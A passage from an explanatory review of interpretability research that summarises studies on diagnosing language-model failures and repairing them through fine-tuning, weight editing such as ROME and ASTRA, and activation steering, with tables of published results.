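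They then ran nine of Pando's methods on both sets. The logit lens tended to gain most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Together, the changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens gained or lost, beyond what the complexity of the rule explained. Plain gradients showed no such relationship. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged.

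Healthier models are sometimes harder to read, though. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models, each to show one of three biases in medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. They used a method related to the logit lens to list the words the activations pointed to. For models with the racial bias, these lists revealed more about the bias when the model had kept more medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49). For models with a gender bias, the lists revealed less when the model had kept better conversational ability (−0.40). These correlations were picked out from many comparisons, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that model quality causes the difference.

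So a tool's success on planted behaviours doesn't show that it will help with natural ones, and a failure may be due to the training. Karvonen and colleagues' test is better in that it uses mistakes nobody planted, but it is limited to behaviours for which someone could find a clean edit.

### Training a model to predict itself

Researchers can also train a model to predict its own behaviour, instead of giving an outside observer a tool. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this, using the results of two kinds of experiment on it. One used activation patching, replacing an activation in a sentence like "Paris is the capital of" with one from the same sentence about Rome. The other removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. The model had to predict whether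 its answer would change and what the new answer would be. The table shows how often it got both right.

| Predictor of Qwen3-8B's answers | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Training made a very large difference, and Qwen learned to predict itself better than Llama learned to predict Qwen. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to privileged access, a model's ability to use information about its own internal state that an outsider doesn't have. The patching task may unfairly favor Qwen, because the predictor's input includes one of Qwen's activations, which Llama has to learn to read. The hint task uses only text, so its larger gap is stronger evidence of privileged access.

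However, being similar to the model under study may matter as much as being that model. In a third task, models learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of behaviour, using tens of thousands of CHIVE's claims. Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B learned to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The researchers then tested both models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one test, a user added an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's view of the answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would score 50%.

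| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predictor | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 86.5% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 55.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 64.5% | 79.5% |

Both trained models improved in both tests, but they did better than Opus in only one of the four comparisons. On new CHIVE claims, their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus's. When the researchers included claims with vague causes, which they had left out of the main test, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

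This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target model's behavior as well as the target did itself. Li and colleagues had found privileged access with the same two models, so the disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model can quickly gain an advantage at predicting how one kind of hint affects it, because this takes little general knowledge of its habits. They suggest that their broader task may need far more training before such an advantage appears.

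A developer who can run a model can test the effect of an edit directly, so they would rather have the model suggest a cause nobody has thought of than predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to explain their own behaviour in writing, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with the transcript alone, because the explanations gave specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong.

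## Does locating the cause of a failure help to repair it?

A developer who has an explanation for a failure can try to repair it by training the model on more examples, editing some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or altering its activations while it runs.

| Repair | What changes | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training on more examples | Many or all of the weights | Which inputs fail, and the right answers to them |
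| Weight editing | A few chosen weights | Which weights to change, and what they should produce instead |
| Altering activations | The activations, on every run | A layer, a direction, and how hard to push |

A developer might repair the review classifier that labels "The food was not bad" negative by training it on a few hundred correctly labelled reviews with "not" before a negative word. The developer doesn't need to know anything about layers, but must identify the failure correctly. Someone who thought the classifier failed on all negation might collect mostly sentences like "The food was not good", which it already gets right. Editing inputs can prevent that mistake. Weight editing and steering also require a location inside the model, which usually comes from interpretability methods.

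### How to judge a repair

A good repair fixes failures, leaves correct answers alone, and works on new cases of the same failure mode. Suppose a model fails on a share e of its inputs, and a repair fixes a share f of the failures but breaks a share b of the correct answers. Then

change in accuracy = e × f − (1 − e) × b

The rarer a model's failures are, the fewer correct answers a repair can break before it lowers overall accuracy. If the model fails on 5% of inputs, a repair that fixes half of the failures and breaks 5% of the correct answers changes accuracy by 2.5 − 4.75 = −2.25 percentage points.

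Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, counted both the errors fixed and the errors introduced in a medical task. Two models read 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. One model, Steerling-8B, has built-in medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. Changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but the model then missed 25 of the 47 it had previously caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and caused 29 new misses. The 17 corrections might have looked like a modest success if reported alone.

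Steering worked better on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best setting corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and lost 4 of the 65 it had caught. These counts leave out any new false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), so Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge it doesn't act on. But the keyword search they used to score the answers missed some good advice, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the model's measured detection rate before steering rose from 45% to 73%, which suggests that the model had caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

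### Why successful patching may not lead to a repair

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in school maths problems or rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars", and three models' answers switched from right to wrong on 29% to 45% of the problems. For each model, they patched 60 of these failures with activations from the original problem, then tried to repair this kind of failure by steering or by training a few layers.

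| Model | Failures fixed by patching | Failures fixed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 (72%) | 27 of 222 (12%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 (5%) | 16 of 305 (5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7%) |

The model with the most localised failures was the easiest to repair, as Han and colleagues had predicted, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Even in Llama, steering left most of the failures that patching could fix. One likely reason is that patching uses an activation from a wording of the same problem that the model gets right, and a deployed model doesn't have that activation. Steering uses an average difference over many problems instead, which loses whatever was specific to each one.

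Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied long calculations in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. In all five models they steered, the logit lens usually showed the wrong sign's lead over the correct one peaking in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a "minus" direction there. On calculus problems, this corrected 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B but only 4 of 108 in Phi-4. Phi-4's wrong signs had very large leads, and about 15 layers contributed to them. Correct signs also tended to emerge late, so knowing that an error emerges late is little help in working out how to fix it.

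### Locate-then-edit

The best-known method for using the location of a failure to repair it is locate-then-edit, which changes a single fact in a model's weights, for example updating Lionel Messi's club from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a version called ROME, which makes its edit in an early or middle MLP at the last token of the subject's name, the location their causal tracing had pointed to.

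ROME treats the MLP's second table of numbers, W, as a memory. At the last token of "Lionel Messi", the table receives a list of numbers k, the key, and outputs Wk, the value. ROME first searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami". It then changes W so that k produces v*. In the simplest version, the edited table's output for any input x is

Wx + (v* − Wk) × (k · x)/(k · k)

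When x = k, the output is v*, and when x is perpendicular to k, the output does not change. An input that overlaps with k by half gets half of the change, so an edit about one person can also affect what the model outputs about others. ROME reduces this effect by accounting for the keys of many other subjects. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the edit over several layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the location found by tracing is the best place to edit. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to overwrite it with a false answer at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved:

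rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing did little to show where to edit, because facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

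ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held where edits failed more often. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while processing a prompt, and that an edit elsewhere can override it. Tracing did help by drawing attention to the subject's last token, which is a good place to edit on average.

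Later work has found some agreement between tracing and editing, but it depends on the editing method. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained six-layer models only on invented facts so that they could check every fact after an edit. In the simplest data set, each of 120,000 subjects had six attributes. Activation patching pointed to the first layer at the subject's position, and ROME worked best there. But when they fine-tuned the model to change ten facts, training the last layers was among the best ways to preserve the other facts, and the patching results had not fully indicated this.

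Iofinova and Alistarh also tested whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it. One data set used facts with the same structure as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". After they changed the equivalent of Mary's employer, the model's answer about where she lived almost never changed to match. The model had probably stored much of this information as separate facts. A repair can therefore pass every test on the edited fact and still leave the model giving contradictory answers.

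An edit can fail even when it is made in a good place. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The best place to edit was much the same as in ordinary models, but edits often failed when the new answer had several tokens. The edits had been designed for a fully blank row, but the model also had to continue from partly filled rows. Including partly filled rows in the design fixed much of the problem without changing where the edits were made.

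### A repair for outdated code

Code models keep writing code for the versions of software libraries they were trained on. If a new release removes the "loop" parameter from the function "wait_for", an older model still includes it and the program fails. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair such failures in *Mind the Gaps* with a weight-editing method called ASTRA. ASTRA takes a description of the new interface and one correct program, and works in four steps.

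1. **Find the failing tokens.** The model reads the correct program and predicts each token from the ones before it. At the end of the call to "wait_for", for example, it prefers a comma to the closing parenthesis. ASTRA treats a token as failing unless its logit is at least 5 above that of its strongest rival. It does this for four wordings of the prompt.
2. **Score the neurons.** A neuron with activation k adds k × w to the residual stream, where w is its own list of numbers. If c is the direction that favours the right token over its rival and s is the final rescaling, the neuron directly contributes k(c · w)/s to the right token's lead. Its score is the sum of the sizes of these contributions over all failing tokens. ASTRA keeps the highest-scoring neurons in a quarter of the layers, on average less than 1% of all MLP neurons.
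3. **Compute the patch.** ASTRA changes w for the chosen neurons so that each failing token gains the lead it lacks.
4. **Check and repeat.** Later layers react to the change, so ASTRA looks for tokens that still fail and corrects them, for up to ten rounds.

Suppose ASTRA has one failing token to correct. Let d be a direction that raises the token's lead by 1, and let s = 1. If the token trails by 2 and needs a lead of 5, its lead must rise by 7. If the two chosen neurons have activations of 2 and 1, ASTRA adds λ × 2 × d to the first neuron's list and λ × 1 × d to the second's, which raises the lead by λ(2² + 1²) = 5λ. So λ must be 7/5 = 1.4.

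When many tokens fail, correcting one also shifts the others that use the same neurons. ASTRA therefore writes one such equation per token and solves them together. The solution is closed-form, so it needs no gradual training. ASTRA also makes smaller changes to neurons that are active on unrelated prompts.

Gu and colleagues tested three code models on 622 Python and 708 Rust tasks, starting each repair from the original weights. They compared ASTRA with three baselines. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits layers 4 to 8. STAR also attributes failures to neurons, but updates them over repeated passes. Low-rank training fits a small set of added weights in ten steps. The table's pass rates are averages over the three models and two languages. The other columns show the change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, on unrelated programming problems.

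| Method | Programs that passed their tests | BLEU change, two larger models | BLEU change, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | | |
| Low-rank training | 35.8% | +0.1% and −2.4% | −0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | −1.4% and −4.8% | −10.8% |
| STAR | 48.4% | +0.2% and −1.6% | −1.7% |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | −0.1% and −2.0% | −4.1% |

ASTRA removed a net 58% of the failures and STAR 35%. ASTRA took 2.7 seconds per repair, about half as long as STAR. Its advantage also held when the researchers reworded the test prompts.

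However, ASTRA learns from a correct program for the same task on which it is tested, so a repair that memorised this program would pass. Showing that the model had learned the new interface would require testing it on other tasks that use the same function. The side-effect test is also mild, because it measures how well the model predicts reference programs, not whether the programs it writes still run. Each repaired model also contains only one repair, while a developer would want to combine hundreds.

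To measure how much locating the failure helped, Gu and colleagues also compared the neurons that an unrestricted patch would change most with the neurons that scored highest for the failure. The overlap was only 15% to 20% of the two sets combined, though unrelated sets would overlap by about 2%. A neuron that already pushes strongly for or against the right token isn't necessarily the best one to change to correct the failure.

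The choice of neurons still made some difference, as pass rates were 8 to 11 points higher with ASTRA's score than with two gradient-based scores. But correcting the tokens one at a time lowered the pass rate by 34 points, and requiring a lead of 1 instead of 5 lowered it by 31. How ASTRA computed the patch therefore mattered much more than which of these scores was used to pick the neurons. The researchers did not test randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much scoring helps compared with picking at random.

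### Training without a location

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) repaired a counting failure without examining the model's internals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each labelled with the number of times the letter "r" appears in it, and tested it on 7,790 other words. They repeated this for "a" and "m". The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

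| Model | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74% | 12.6% | 1.60% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training on "r" left only 57 errors on that letter. Even if GPT-4o had previously got all 57 of those words right, the training turned less than 1% of its 6,602 correct answers into errors. Conde and colleagues did not test whether the training harmed any other abilities.

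One suggested explanation is that GPT-4o learned how many r's each token contains. That can't be the full explanation, because training on "r" also removed most errors on "m". Perhaps the model already had information about spelling and learned to use it for counting, but then it is puzzling that counting "a" hardly improved. The repair works well on new words, even though nobody knows exactly what it changed.

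Letter counting is ideal for this approach because a simple program can produce any number of correct answers. When correct answers are hard to obtain, or ordinary training does too much damage to the model, it may help to restrict which weights can change. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for MLP units whose removal corrected wrong answers without spoiling right ones. They then trained only those units, about 1.4% of the total. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 80% to 91%, 3 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. Across all their repairs, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight unrelated benchmarks.

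This is the best evidence here that choosing where to change a model can improve a repair, but the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is small. The method chooses the location by trying out repairs, so it doesn't require an explanation of the failure. Similarly, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a few weights, in places chosen by experiment, beat the best specialised editing methods.

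### Why a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis

Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful repair does not prove that the developer found the cause. They started from an earlier experiment that had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the model Alpaca-7B, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Steering at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads had much less effect.

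Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. The edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did many edits at random heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits were just as effective, though none of those 5 heads had stood out in the probes.

Edits at many places in a model can repair the same failure because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the review classifier fails because attention in layer 3 never carries "not" to "bad". An edit in layer 11 that adds to the logit for "positive" whenever a review contains both words could fix "The food was not bad" without correcting the fault in layer 3. Similarly, switching off "Bible-verse" neurons helped Llama compare 9.8 and 9.11, but this doesn't prove that Llama had represented the numbers as verses. A repair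 doesn't require a diagnosis either. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a user study in which one participant, after four attempts at steering, corrected an error caused by text in an image without having identified the problem or the component responsible.

A failed repair is also weak evidence against a diagnosis. Reversing a late MLP in Qwen2.5-32B made more correct list counts wrong than it fixed, but the MLP may still have contributed to the original errors, because a component can contribute to errors on some inputs and help on others.

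A repair is better evidence for a diagnosis when the diagnosis also predicts what the repair will break. If the direction that Agarwal and colleagues subtracted represents minus signs in general, and not mistakes, then removing it should spoil correct minus signs but leave correct plus signs intact. On determinant problems in Llama-3.3-70B, removing it spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. This makes the subtraction a terrible repair, but it is strong evidence that the direction represents minus signs in general.
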